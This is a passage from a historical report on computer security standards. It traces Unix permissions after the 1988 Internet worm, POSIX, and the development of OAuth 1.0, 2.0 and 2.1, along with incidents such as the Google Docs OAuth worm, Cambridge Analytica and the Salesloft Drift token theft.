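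Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. GAO wrote that it "reportedly" infected "up to 6,000" on a network of over 60,000. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later recalled that the 6,000 figure came from someone's guess that the Internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. The abstract of *Viruses* (Zalud, 1989), a trade magazine article, gives 6,200 computers and $96 million in disruption, and puts the worm in the wrong year. Thousands of infections is plausible, but the cost estimate deserves little weight. The worm still counts as a major incident here because it disrupted most of the country's large research centres.

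The worm got into machines in several ways. It exploited a flaw in a program that showed users on other machines who was logged in. An overlong request could overwrite part of the program's memory and make it run the sender's instructions. The worm also used a debugging feature in the widely used mail program sendmail, which let a message deliver commands instead of text. It guessed weak passwords and took advantage of machines that let in users from other machines without asking for a password.

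File permissions were mostly irrelevant to how the worm spread. They determine what a program may do with the authority it already has. The worm took over programs that were running legitimately, or logged in as a real user with the right password, and the permission checks then worked as designed. The main exception was the password file. Unix scrambled the passwords but usually let every user read the file, so the worm could scramble its guesses and compare the results. Stricter permissions on the scrambled passwords would have made guessing harder. Some versions of Unix already kept them in a separate file that ordinary users couldn't read, and others later did the same.

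Least privilege might have limited what an intruder could do after breaking in, but neither it nor classification labels would have closed these entry points. Tinto (1989), in *Computer Viruses*, a technical paper from the Orange Book's publisher, conceded that mandatory controls as normally used did not stop such programs from spreading. He nevertheless argued that the Orange Book already covered most of the available defences, although these were only partial, and he didn't think the worm had shown a need for different criteria.

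### What the worm changed

The clearest institutional response to the worm was the CERT Coordination Center, which the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, founded at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks. Sites had struggled to pass on information and distribute repairs during the worm, so CERT's role was to share warnings and coordinate help during attacks. It had no power to set access-control rules or make anyone follow its advice.

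Programmers at several universities analysed the worm and produced patches for the flaws within days. Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. GAO had noted that the law was untested in such cases and left some terms undefined. A jury convicted Morris in January 1990. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, community service and a fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991.

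Other weaknesses remained after the worm. GAO found that in later break-ins, intruders got into several systems through a known software hole. In one case the vendor hadn't supplied the fix, and in another the site had received it but not installed it. Nobody was responsible for security across the Internet, so GAO recommended a central group to coordinate it. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses* covered the July 1989 congressional hearing, where a GAO official said security had improved since the attack. Unix kept its nine permission bits and its all-powerful superuser.

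### POSIX and portability

By the 1980s, many companies sold their own versions of Unix, and a program written for one often needed changes to run on another. A users' association called /usr/group published a common description of the system's functions in 1984. The IEEE, an engineering association that issues technical standards, took over the work and published a trial version in 1986. In August 1988 it approved the full standard, IEEE 1003.1, known as POSIX.1.

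The standard's stated purpose was to let developers move application source code between systems. A program that sets a file's mode to 640, for example, should have the same effect on every conforming system. So the committee wrote down the existing permissions for owner, group and others, the set-user-ID bit and the mask that removes permissions from new files. It didn't specify the mask's initial value, so manufacturers still chose how open new files would be.

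The committee did consider stronger security. POSIX.1 refers to "appropriate privileges" instead of a superuser, so that a manufacturer could divide up the superuser's powers. It also lets systems add other access controls alongside the permission bits, with conditions meant to keep ordinary programs working. The standard's rationale says these allowances are for environments with more rigorous security needs. The Orange Book's customers were one example.

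A separate POSIX group tried to standardise those stronger controls. Its drafts, eventually numbered 1003.1e and 1003.2c, covered access control lists, mandatory labels, audit logs, a way to divide the superuser's powers, and a second kind of label for information. Most of these features correspond closely to the Orange Book's requirements.

The drafts' access lists would have let a file's owner give a named user, such as Jones, permission to read and write. But older programs used only the nine permission bits. If one of them removed write permission from a file's group, its programmer would expect that only the owner could still write, unless the bits for others allowed it. The drafts therefore added a mask that limits the permissions of every named user and group. If the mask allows only reading, Jones can't write to the file, even though his own entry permits it.

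The IEEE stopped sponsoring the drafts in January 1998. Andreas Grünbacher, who worked on access lists for Linux, wrote in *POSIX Access Control Lists on Linux* (2003) that standardising so many different areas had proved too ambitious. Some parts were of high quality, but the documents as a whole weren't ready for publication. POSIX.1 was easier to standardise because it mostly described features that Unix systems already shared. Developers of Linux and other systems adopted the access lists from the drafts anyway, and these became a de facto standard that people still call "POSIX ACLs".

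### Did the worm produce the standard?

The 1988 Internet worm couldn't have led to POSIX.1, because the IEEE approved the standard less than three months before the worm appeared. The 1984 and 1986 texts were earlier still, and the Orange Book and the federal C2 policy also preceded the worm. The worm may still have made buyers more interested in security.

| Unix event | Date | Time from the worm |
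|---|---|---|
| Launch | About 1969–70; on the PDP-11 in February 1971 | 17 to 19 years before |
| First mechanism | 1971 | 17 years before |
| First major incident | 2 November 1988 | – |
| Shared specification | August 1988; trial version in 1986 | Less than 3 months before |
| Secure default | Partial: the mask, released in 1979 | 9 years before |

Choosing an earlier incident would change part of this order. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at a laboratory in Berkeley, noticed an intruder who went on to enter more than thirty computers, many of them military. At Berkeley the intruder exploited a mail-moving program that ran with the superuser's authority and could put files where he had no right to put them. The program was a confused deputy of the kind Ritchie had described in 1977, and the intrusion involved Unix permissions much more directly than the worm did. If the intrusion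 counts as the first major incident, the trial version of POSIX.1 still came before it, but the final version came about two years after it. The final version kept the set-user-ID bit.

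## OAuth 1.0 and the sharing of passwords between websites

Unix permissions work inside one computer, for users who have accounts on it. By the mid-2000s many people kept their email, photos and contacts with several web companies and wanted these services to work together. A new social network, for example, could find a user's friends by reading the address book in her Gmail account. Websites had no common way to grant each other that kind of access, so the network asked for her Gmail password and logged in as her.

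In *Public nuisance #1*, Messina (2007) described asking users for their passwords to other sites as "more or less commonplace across all social network sites". One company, Plaxo, gave away a ready-made widget so that other sites could do the same. The web developer Jeremy Keith named the practice the "password anti-pattern". That October, the programmer Willison (2007) pointed out that sites had been scraping address books for years.

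As with Jane and the printing site, a shared password gave access to the whole account until the user changed it. A site with the login could even change the password, according to *Background*, a history of OAuth (Parecki, 2016). Messina noted that a Gmail password also gave access to Google's payment service. A user who changed her password to cut off one site had to give the new one to every other site that she still wanted to have access. Sharing passwords also got people used to typing them into any page with a password prompt, the habit that phishing depends on.

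Large companies also asked users for their passwords to other sites. In notes from 2008, Willison mocked Facebook for telling users never to enter their Facebook password on another site while asking for their webmail passwords. A month later he found Google collecting passwords for Hotmail and Yahoo accounts, although both services by then offered a safe way to fetch contacts.

G-Archiver, a program that backed up Gmail accounts, showed the danger of sharing passwords. In March 2008 a user discovered that it also emailed every customer's username and password to its author. Adida's (2008) *Bad and Good News on the “just give me your password” front* publicised the case. The man who found the passwords said he deleted the emails, closed the account and told Google, so Techdirt's *Google Shores Up Email Security With Contacts API* concluded that the leak had apparently done no major harm.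 OAuth 1.0 was already finished when the leak was discovered.

### Six companies, six schemes

Several companies had solved the problem for their own users. Flickr, the photo-sharing site, gave each outside application its own token. The user chose how much access the token gave and could revoke it without affecting any other application. Google had AuthSub, Yahoo had BBAuth, AOL had OpenAuth, and Microsoft had a similar system for Windows Live. Facebook gave each application a secret with which to sign its requests.

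None of these schemes worked with the others. Messina explained in *Announcing OAuth 1.0 Public Draft 1* that an independent developer, such as Matt Biddulph of the travel site Dopplr, could either support one scheme or write separate code for every company. Most developers instead asked users for their passwords, which worked everywhere.

Mechanisms for delegated authority existed, but without a shared specification they did little to stop password sharing. Incompatibility wasn't the only cause, since Google had plenty of programmers to work around it and still asked for Hotmail passwords.

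### From OpenID to OAuth

OAuth began with a problem caused by OpenID, a system that let people sign in to one website with an identity from another. In November 2006 Blaine Cook, Twitter's chief architect, was working on OpenID support. Outside programs needed a user's Twitter password to use Twitter's API (the interface it offered to other software), but people who signed in with OpenID wouldn't have one.

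Ma.gnolia, a bookmarking site, had the same difficulty with small desktop programs called Dashboard widgets. Cook, Chris Messina and Ma.gnolia's Larry Halff met David Recordon, who worked on OpenID, to look for a solution. They concluded that no open standard existed for delegating access to an API, according to a Wikipedia history reposted in *🌱-oauth* (infominer, 2019). A discussion group followed in April 2007. Cook told the group he wanted something like the Flickr, Google and Yahoo schemes, but "published as an open standard".

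Kellan Elliott-McCrea of Flickr wanted people to be able to post their photos to Twitter without giving Flickr their Twitter passwords. In *Flickr, Twitter, OAuth*, he recalls a late night when the group working on OAuth picked out the smallest set of features that the existing schemes had in common. Their half-page description became the first draft. The POSIX committee had also mostly written down what existing systems shared.

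The founders gave two kinds of motive. Messina's announcement of the first public draft, in September 2007, described the OpenID problem and the waste of having so many schemes. Cook recalled a security motive in a remark that Willison (2008) posted the following August, saying he had worried that if Twitter's API became popular, "we'd be spreading passwords all around the web". Neither man named a past incident. Cook was anticipating harm, much as Ware's task force had with military computers.

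The drafting went quickly. Messina counted three public drafts and four months of regular meetings before the final one. Hammer-Lahav, who edited the text, dates the stable version to October 2007, while Parecki writes that the community declared it final at a workshop by the end of that year. The OAuth wiki lists seventeen authors, including employees of Twitter, Flickr, Google, Ma.gnolia and the blogging company Six Apart.

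### How Jane's photo reaches the printer

Hammer-Lahav and Cook (2008), in *OAuth*, the version they submitted to the IETF, work through Jane's print order in detail. Beforehand, the printing site registers with the photo site and receives a key, which works like a username for the printing site itself, and a matching secret. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. **Request token.** Jane asks the printing site to print vacation.jpg. The printing site tries to fetch the photo, and the photo site refuses because the photo is private. The printing site then asks for a request token. This token cannot open anything yet. Its only use is to collect Jane's approval.
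2. **User approval.** The printing site sends Jane's browser to the photo site, along with the request token and a callback address to which she should return. She signs in there, so only the photo site sees her password. It tells her who is asking and for what, and she approves. Her browser then goes back to the callback address.
3. **Access token.** The printing site hands in the approved request token, which works only once. In return it gets an access token and a second secret that belongs to that token.
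4. **Signed request.** The printing site asks for vacation.jpg with the access token and a signature. The photo site checks both and sends the photo.

The signature proves that the printing site knows both secrets without sending them. The printing site first joins up the details of its request: the method (GET, which means "fetch"), the web address, and a sorted list of everything else, such as the file name, the token and the time. It then calculates

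signature = HMAC-SHA1(key: both secrets, message: method & address & sorted details)

HMAC-SHA1 turns a message and a secret key into a short code that nobody can practically produce without the key. The photo site has both secrets, so it repeats the calculation and compares the results. If someone changes the file name in transit, the codes won't match. Each request also carries a single-use random string, so the photo site can reject a copy that someone intercepts and resends.

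Jane's password stays private, but many of the safeguards on delegated authority were optional. Access tokens could expire or cover only some data, but they didn't have to. Services "should" let users revoke them, which in specifications means a strong recommendation. Hammer-Lahav and Cook acknowledged that OAuth had no built-in way to set a token's scope, which they left to each service. In their example, the photo site asks Jane to grant the printer access to her private photos in general, although it needs only one.

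Another drawback was that the photo site needed readable copies of the secrets to check signatures, so it couldn't store them in scrambled form, as Unix did with passwords. Hammer-Lahav and Cook warned that anyone who stole the database of secrets could act for any user.

### Twitter keeps accepting passwords

Twitter employed the person who started OAuth, built a private prototype by August 2007 and pledged that September to adopt the protocol. But its API kept accepting passwords through Basic Authentication, an older web standard in which a program sends the username and password with every request.

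In the August 2008 remark, Cook said that OAuth had taken longer to finish than Twitter's API had taken to become popular, and so "many Twitter users' passwords are scattered pretty carelessly around the web". This explains the first year better than the second, because the specification was complete by the end of 2007 and Twitter still had no public version of OAuth a year later.

Alex Payne, who led work on the API, had practical objections, which Messina quoted at length in *Twitter and the Password Anti-Pattern*. Payne thought that novices would get lost bouncing between an application and a browser, that phishers could imitate the process, and that the need for new programming tools would discourage developers. Messina conceded that these were good points but complained that Twitter had stayed away from the groups trying to solve the problems.

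Messina wrote at the start of 2009, just after a small service called Twply had collected more than 800 Twitter usernames and passwords and its owner had promptly auctioned the service. He argued that most people who ran sites that asked for passwords meant no harm, but that hackers break into servers and that a company's data passes to the new owner when the company is sold.

Twply involved hundreds of accounts and no documented large loss, so it doesn't qualify as a major incident. It also didn't start Twitter's move to OAuth. Twitter had acknowledged in August 2008 that it was switching, and Willison was asking about the promised test version two weeks before he reported the sale.

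That January, Willison (2009) quoted a commenter who doubted that OAuth would have helped much, because a malicious application with permission to read and write on Twitter could still do most of what a user might fear. This was a fair objection to broad permissions, but a user could revoke that application's access without affecting any others, and the application wouldn't learn a password that she might also use elsewhere.

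### The session fixation flaw

Twitter was publicly testing OAuth by April 2009, when developers discovered a flaw in the protocol itself. CGISecurity's *OAuth Session Fixation Security Flaw Discovered* (2009) quotes the official advisory, which described an attack that requires no stolen password or malicious website.

Suppose an attacker with an account at the printing site starts an order, and the site obtains a request token. He saves the link to the approval page instead of following it, and persuades Jane to click it. She arrives at the real photo site, which asks whether she trusts a legitimate printing site, and she agrees. The attacker then returns to the printing site and finishes his order. The printing site exchanges the approved token for access to Jane's photos and connects them to the attacker's account.

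OAuth 1.0 didn't ensure that the person who approved a request was the person who had started it. The printing site became a confused deputy because it used Jane's authority on behalf of someone else. The usual advice about phishing, to check the web address before signing in, wouldn't have protected her.

On 17 April a developer warned the OAuth mailing list that attackers could abuse the callback step, as he recounts in *Guess it’s time to wait for OAuth 1.1* (2009). At about the same time, Hammer-Lahav heard of a security flaw in Twitter's version. According to webdailyfind's *How the OAuth Security Battle Was Won, Open Web Style* (2009), Hammer-Lahav realised while talking with colleagues at a small industry gathering that the problem went far beyond Twitter.

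Twitter switched OAuth off on 20 April without saying why. Payne (2009) later explained in *Twitter's official comment on our disabling of OAuth* that the main providers, including Yahoo, Google and Netflix, had agreed to keep even the flaw's existence secret until they were all ready. The advisory appeared on 23 April. Sanford, a Twitter developer, announced that, as a stopgap, request tokens would expire quickly and users would return only to an address the application had registered in advance.

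A revision called OAuth 1.0a provided the lasting fix by changing two steps of the exchange. The printing site had to declare its callback address in the first signed request, where an attacker could not alter it. After Jane approved, the photo site sent a new code back through her browser, and the printing site had to present that code to get an access token. An attacker who had only started the order would never receive the code.

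*OAuth 1.0a changes and PIN-based authentication shipped* (Williams, 2009) announced that Twitter had adopted the changes on 9 June. The community formally replaced the old specification on 24 June, about ten weeks after the mailing-list warning. The notice on the old specification, discussed in *Confused about OAuth 1.0 vs 1.0a and Twitter API docs* (Hedlund, 2010), gave the session fixation attack as the reason. The revision was clearly a response, but to the discovery of the flaw rather than to a major incident, because no large harm from the flaw is publicly known. Instructions for developers lagged. In January 2010 Hedlund checked the code examples and found none that handled the new code.

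A limited security review had missed the flaw. In an interview with Adams (2009), in *Bringing OAuth to the IETF*, Hammer-Lahav said that two or three people from two companies had examined the protocol's security. He called OAuth "not really a standard" yet and wanted the IETF's experts to look at it. Cook also had a commercial reason for going to the IETF, because businesses were reluctant to trust "a bunch of Web guys". They had submitted their draft to the IETF in September 2008, before the flaw was found, so the flaw can't have prompted the submission.

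### The end of password access

Twitter told developers in December 2009 that its API would stop accepting passwords. It first planned to do this on 30 June 2010, then moved the date to the end of August. According to *Twitter API & the Basic Auth Shutdown* (Singletary, 2010), most programs that used passwords could make 150 requests for data an hour, and Twitter would cut that limit by 15 every weekday from 17 August.

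At 16:26 UTC on 31 August, an engineer set the allowance to zero. Some hobbyists were furious. In a reply to *On the demise of basic authentication* (Singletary, 2010), one said that Twitter's notice had reached him two days after the change. In September, nelhage (2010) showed that Twitter still accepted passwords from old versions of its own Android app and from any program that pretended to be one.

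Singletary justified the change by saying that OAuth protected users "notably better" than passwords did, though he cautioned that it was not a cure-all. He didn't cite Twply or any other incident.

Tokens created new problems. In November 2009 The Register (2009) reported that a Twitter token kept working after the user changed her password. An intruder who had authorised an application could keep his access until she found the token and revoked it by hand. When Twitter explained the switch to its users in 2010, it presented this behaviour as a convenience, because their applications would keep working. That is convenient after a routine password change, but a user who changed her password because of a break-in could wrongly believe she had locked the intruder out.

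The security company F-Secure found a simpler abuse around the time of the cut-off. A spam link led to an application called "Lady Gaga photos". If a user pressed "Allow", the application posted more spam from her account and made her follow two strangers. It never needed her password, and OAuth worked as its designers intended.

### Five dates for OAuth 1.0

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Launch | Mid-2000s, with no single launch date |
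| First mechanism | April 2007 at the latest: the Flickr, Google and Yahoo schemes |
| First major incident | None that clearly qualifies by August 2010 |
| Shared specification | October 2007: OAuth 1.0; revised in June 2009 |
| Secure default | 31 August 2010, for Twitter's API |

The empty cell in the middle of the table may not mean that no incident occurred. A program with a user's password impersonates her, so Twitter couldn't easily tell misuse from her own activity. Some of the passwords that Cook described as scattered around the web may have been misused without anyone tracing the damage to password sharing. But a large incident that nobody noticed can't have prompted the specification.

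Those people were mostly developers at web companies, who wanted their services to connect and disliked asking for passwords. They took about a year to get from Cook's OpenID problem to a shared text. Twitter then took almost three more years to make OAuth compulsory, largely because its popularity depended on outside developers, who found passwords easier. No one could set a default for the whole web. While Twitter was moving outside applications to OAuth, TechRadar's *Exposed* found that Twitter was still asking its own users for their webmail passwords.

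## OAuth 2.0 and the misuse of granted access

OAuth 1.0 let Jane avoid giving out her password, but many developers found it hard to use, and its designers had built it mainly for websites. In November 2009 its editor proposed dropping a planned version 1.1 and writing a substantially different 2.0. Parecki gives two aims for the rewrite, neither of which came from an incident. It was meant to simplify the parts that confused developers, and to support mobile apps, which OAuth 1.0 couldn't support safely.

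Mobile apps had trouble protecting the secret that an application needs to sign its requests. A website can keep its secret on its own server, but a mobile app puts it on every user's phone. Lodderstedt (2013) warned in *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* that anyone with a complete copy of an app can extract the secret.

### Tokens without signatures

With OAuth 2.0, Jane's print order runs as follows:

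1. The printing site sends Jane's browser to the photo site with its own identifier, a return address and the scope it wants, such as permission to read her holiday album.
2. Jane signs in at the photo site and approves. The photo site sends her browser back with a short-lived authorization code.
3. The printing site contacts the photo site directly and exchanges the code for an access token, often with a refresh token as well.
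4. The printing site requests vacation.jpg over an encrypted connection and includes the access token. It signs nothing.
5. The access token expires, typically after minutes or hours. If the printing site still needs access, it uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking Jane again.

An OAuth 2.0 access token is normally a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. Flanagan (2026) compares it to cash in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. Under OAuth 1.0, a thief who intercepted a token still needed two secrets to use it. OAuth 2.0 instead relies on encryption to stop thieves from intercepting the token.

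Large services often issue access tokens that a server can check without looking them up in a central database. This is faster, but it makes a token hard to cancel before it expires, so access tokens should be short-lived. To get new ones, the application uses a refresh token, which lasts longer. It sends the refresh token only to the server that issued it, and that server can refuse it at any time. OAuth 2.0 also gives applications a standard way to ask for a scope, although each service decides what its scopes cover.

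Facebook, Google, Salesforce and others built their systems from the working group's tenth draft, published in July 2010, and rarely updated them. The group settled many later disagreements by moving the disputed parts into separate documents. By the time Hardt published the finished specification in October 2012, the group had renamed it a "framework" and added a warning that different versions might not work together.

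The final specification allowed a form of password sharing in which an application could collect Jane's username and password itself and exchange them for a token.

### The editor resigns

Hammer-Lahav, who by then called himself Eran Hammer, had edited the drafts for three years. According to The Register's *OAuth 2.0 standard editor quits, takes name off spec* (2012), he resigned in June 2012 and gave his reasons in a blog post in late July. Strubbl (2017) saved a copy of the post, in which Hammer called OAuth 2.0 "the biggest professional disappointment of my career". He wrote that no single incident had made him leave.

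Hammer's main security objection was to bearer tokens. The specification no longer tied a token to the application that received it, and relied entirely on the encrypted connection for security. He also thought that expiring tokens created more work for developers than dropping signatures saved, because every application now had to track and renew its tokens.

He objected just as strongly to how much the specification left open. It required no specific token type, no expiry and no set way for an application to identify itself, so "pretty much anything can be called OAuth 2.0 compliant". He conceded that an expert could build a secure system from it, but thought most developers would not. He blamed the makers of business software, who, he said, had outlasted the web developers in the group and wanted a flexible framework to fit their existing products. He predicted major security failures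 within a couple of years.

Hannes Tschofenig, who co-chaired the group, wrote in *Oauth blog post* (2012) that an editor had stepped down because the group disagreed with him about a security decision, and that there was "nothing uncommon" in that. Elsewhere in the IETF's *Oauth blog post* (2012) thread, he answered the charge of corporate dominance by pointing to the mix of small and large companies on the mailing list. He also hoped that most web developers would use a ready-made library and never need to read the specification.

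Shane Weeden (2012) replied more fully in *OAuth 2.0 Musings*. He built an IBM product that used OAuth and acknowledged that this gave him a bias. He agreed that bearer tokens need careful protection, but said that passwords and every other credential do too, and he didn't think his customers considered signatures worth the complexity. Renewing a token took one simple request and no cryptography in the application. He accepted that OAuth 2.0 didn't guarantee that systems would work together, but thought this mattered less when applications were so easy to write.

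Hammer and Weeden disagreed partly over whether the work should fall on every application developer, who would have to implement signatures, or on everyone who stores or transmits bearer tokens, who would have to protect them. Hammer's side soon had an example from the researcher Egor Homakov. According to Dark Reading, he combined Facebook's version of OAuth 2.0 with a bug in Chrome to obtain credentials for any application the user had already authorised. But this was a demonstration, and the largest incidents of the following years mostly had other causes.

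### A counterfeit Google Docs

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began to receive emails, often from people they knew, saying that someone had shared a document with them. Zdrnja (2017), in *OAUTH phishing against Google Docs*, warned that day that the link led to Google's own authorization service. A user who checked the web address would have found it genuine. The page asked the user to give access to an app that appeared to be Google Docs but belonged to an attacker.

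According to Auth0, a company that sells login systems, the app could read, send, delete and manage a user's email if the user agreed. The app used this access to send the same message to the user's contacts, which made it a worm. VICE reported that it tricked around one million people before Google shut it down, just over an hour after the first reports.

No passwords leaked, and signed requests wouldn't have stopped the worm. Google issued each token to the same app that misused it, so the app could have signed its requests correctly. The worm counts as a major incident because of its scale, although the harm to each person may have been slight. According to Google's investigation, the attacker used contact information and no other data was exposed.

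Within weeks, Google tightened its checks on new apps that asked for users' data and sent some of them for human review. In July 2017 it began to show a warning screen before users could authorise an unverified app. After the first fixes, researchers at the security company Proofpoint could still create an app called "Google Docs" or "Google Drive".

### The warning from 2011

André DeMarre, a developer, had described this attack almost six years earlier. On 4 October 2011, he asked the OAuth mailing list to imagine an attacker who registers an application with a service called Foobar and names it "Google, Inc." Foobar then tells its users that Google, Inc. is requesting access to their accounts. They trust both companies, so they agree. If Foobar were a social platform, he added, the application could use its tokens to spread links from its victims' accounts, "becoming a sort of worm".

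DeMarre thought OAuth 2.0 made the attack easier because an attacker no longer needed a request token before distributing links to the approval page.

He suggested remedies that would take little work. Foobar could say "an application calling itself Google, Inc." and display the address the user's browser would return to. *Creating a Safer OAuth User-Experience* (Youn, 2011) had already raised the general problem in April, recommending that services make approval easier to understand, follow least privilege and audit outside applications.

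The replies on the list were friendly but slow. Torsten Lodderstedt, who was editing the threat model, asked how this differed from a threat already in the draft. DeMarre explained that the existing entry covered an attacker who impersonates a registered application, while his attacker registers a new one and receives valid credentials. Mark McGloin of IBM agreed that the threat model had missed this. He said application registration was out of scope for the specification, but offered to add a warning for developers. In January 2012 Hammer asked whether the document should cover the attack, and DeMarre volunteered to write the text in "one or two days".

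He never did. In 2012 he also reported the problem to Google, which paid him a modest bounty. By his account, Google told him it would detect and react to impostors but wouldn't check that an app's branding matched its web address.

A week after the worm, DeMarre apologised to the mailing list and asked whether the group's new security document should include the threat. Lodderstedt (2017) replied in *Phishing with Client Application Name Spoofing* and promised to add it to his list. The document came out in January 2025 without a section on counterfeit application names. Its closest advice covers attackers who register an application so that a trusted service will redirect people to a phishing page.

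Google knew about the attack in 2012 and chose a different defence, so a paragraph warning of it in an advisory document might have changed little. Google changed its policy only after the attack had claimed a million victims, and then did so within weeks. Even then, the group's security document did not give the warning its own section.

### Facebook friends who never agreed

The Cambridge Analytica scandal also involved an app with valid permission. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, created a personality quiz that ran on Facebook's interface for outside developers. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook users could let an app collect their friends' data as well as their own, so the quiz gathered data on people who had never installed it. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

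Kogan broke Facebook's rules for developers by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook could have revoked the quiz's tokens, but doing so wouldn't have retrieved data that had already left its servers. The underlying problem was that Facebook let people delegate access to other people's information. OAuth didn't address this, since its specification doesn't define whose data a scope may include.

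The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had publicly warned about this in November 2011, when it announced a complaint against Facebook. The FTC said that restricting information to "Friends Only" didn't keep it from the apps that those friends used. Facebook settled the case, but apps continued to have this access.

Facebook announced tighter limits on apps before the scandal. In April 2014, it announced a new version of its interface that removed most access to friends' data and required Facebook's approval before apps could request more sensitive permissions. It explained that people were often surprised when a friend shared their information with an app. Existing apps, including Kogan's, could keep using the old version for another year. The Guardian first reported on Kogan's data in December 2015, and the story became a worldwide scandal in March 2018.

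Facebook therefore announced its most important restriction almost four years before the scandal, around the time Kogan was collecting the data. Other restrictions were clearly a response to the scandal, since Mark Zuckerberg announced them in a March 2018 statement about Cambridge Analytica. Apps would lose access to a person's data if that person hadn't used them for three months, and developers would have to sign a contract before requesting private data such as posts. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the earlier settlement.

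### The tokens stolen from Drift

The theft of tokens from Drift in 2025 is closer to what Hammer had feared. Drift is a chat service for company websites, owned by Salesloft. Many of its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. Salesloft later said that an intruder had entered its GitHub account months earlier, then reached Drift's cloud systems and taken the tokens.

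The intruder used the stolen OAuth tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's advisory on the theft (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how the intruder exported large amounts of customer data and searched it for more credentials, including passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud. One stolen set of tokens could therefore give access to unrelated systems. The intruder also read email in a very small number of Google accounts connected to Drift. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* puts the number of affected Salesloft customers at up to 700.

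On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed the app from its marketplace. Eight days later, Google revoked the tokens for Drift's email connection and disabled its own integration with Drift. These measures limited the damage from one product but didn't set a new rule for others.

Lodderstedt's threat model had described this kind of theft in January 2013, warning that an attacker who breached a web application could obtain every refresh token it held. The recommended precautions included narrow scopes, revocable tokens and strong authentication of the application, which would make a stolen refresh token useless without the application's own credential.

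It is less clear that OAuth 1.0 would have prevented the theft. An application has to store the secrets it uses to sign requests, and an intruder deep inside its systems may be able to take those as well as the tokens. Signatures protect better against someone who sees only the tokens, for example in a log file. The result would have depended on where Drift kept its secrets.

### What RFC 9700 requires

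The IETF published new security advice, RFC 9700, seven months before the Drift theft. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, gives several reasons for the new advice. Attackers were still exploiting weaknesses that the 2013 threat model had mostly covered. Banks, health services and governments had adopted OAuth and needed stricter protection. Applications now connected to services that their developers hadn't chosen in advance, and browsers had changed.

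Its main requirements each address a known kind of attack:

| Attack | Requirement |
|---|---|
| An attacker gets a service to send a code or token to the wrong address | Services must match return addresses exactly |
| An attacker uses a stolen authorization code | Apps that can't keep a secret must use PKCE, a one-time check on the code; services must support it |
| Tokens leak through web addresses or browser history | Apps should not receive access tokens through the browser's address |
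| An app collects the user's password | Nobody may use this option |
| A malicious service tricks an app into handing over another service's code | Apps that use several services must have a defence |
| A thief reuses a stolen access token | Services should tie tokens to one app and limit where they work |

Some services let an application register a pattern for its return address, such as any address within its own domain, with an asterisk in place of the variable part. If a service let the asterisk stand for any characters, it would accept an address on an attacker's site as long as the expected domain name appeared later in the address. Lodderstedt and colleagues report that attackers had successfully exploited flaws of this kind, and that requiring an exact match removes the need to interpret patterns.

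PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange, began as a protection for mobile apps. Before Jane approves anything, the application invents a random value, called the verifier, and sends the photo site only a scrambled version of it:

challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

SHA-256 is a one-way calculation, like the scrambling of Unix passwords. When the application exchanges its authorization code for a token, it must send the original verifier. The photo site repeats the calculation and compares the results. Someone who has stolen only the code doesn't know the verifier, so they can't get a token.

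If an app can't keep a secret, the service must either tie the refresh token to that copy of the app or replace the token each time the app uses it. If a thief copies Jane's token and both the thief and her app try to use it, the second to try will present a token that the service has already replaced. The service can't distinguish the thief from the app, so it cancels the current token, and her app has to ask for approval again.

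A service "should" tie access tokens to a cryptographic key that the application holds. This is the measure most relevant to Drift, but it is only a recommendation. An intruder who steals both the key and the token can still use the token, though an application can keep its key in protected hardware.

RFC 9700 counts as a response to attacks, because it cites continued exploitation as a reason. But it wasn't a response to the Google Docs worm, since the group was already drafting it when DeMarre wrote to the list a week after the worm. It was published almost eight years later.

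### OAuth 2.1 and the return of signatures

In his resignation post, Hammer hoped someone would reduce OAuth 2.0 to ten useful pages, which he called "A 2.1 that's really 1.5". Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt now edit a specification called OAuth 2.1, which is far longer than ten pages and more a consolidation than a new protocol. It combines OAuth 2.0 with later advice, makes PKCE standard, and drops the options for collecting passwords and for sending access tokens through the browser's address.

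Lodderstedt and colleagues described OAuth 2.1 as "under development" in January 2025. It still appears to be a draft in late 2026, more than five years after work on it began. Services can already follow most of its rules through RFC 9700, which makes the delay less important.

The security advice is also still changing. In December 2025 the working group released a draft, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni et al., 2025), which covers threats discovered since the earlier documents. In September 2026, fourteen years after Hammer resigned, the group was still debating how much proof should accompany a token. One proposal would have applications sign their web requests with a key tied to the token. OAuth already has a method for proving possession of a key, called DPoP, and Flanagan cautions that discussion of the new one doesn't mean the group has accepted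 it.

### Changes to the specification and to platform policy

Specifications and platform policies changed for different reasons:

| Change | Type | Date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Specification | October 2012 | Demand for simpler code and mobile support |
| Facebook's limits on friends' data, and app review | Platform policy | Announced April 2014 | Criticism from regulators and surprised users |
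| Google's stricter checks on apps | Platform policy | May to July 2017 | The Google Docs worm |
| Facebook's further limits | Platform policy | From March 2018 | The Cambridge Analytica scandal |
| RFC 9700 | Specification | January 2025 | Years of smaller attacks and new uses |

Platforms could act faster than the OAuth working group because each controlled its own service. Google could delay a suspicious app without anyone else's agreement. The working group had to write rules for services of every size, and it had left app vetting out of its specification. Yet the Google Docs worm and Kogan's quiz depended largely on which apps a platform admitted and what access it let them request.

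| OAuth 2.0 event | Date |
|---|---|
| Launch | 2010, when large companies adopted the drafts |
| First mechanism | 2010: scopes and refresh tokens in those drafts |
| First major incident | About 2014, for Kogan's data collection; May 2017, if the date of public disclosure in 2018 is used instead |
| Shared specification | October 2012 |
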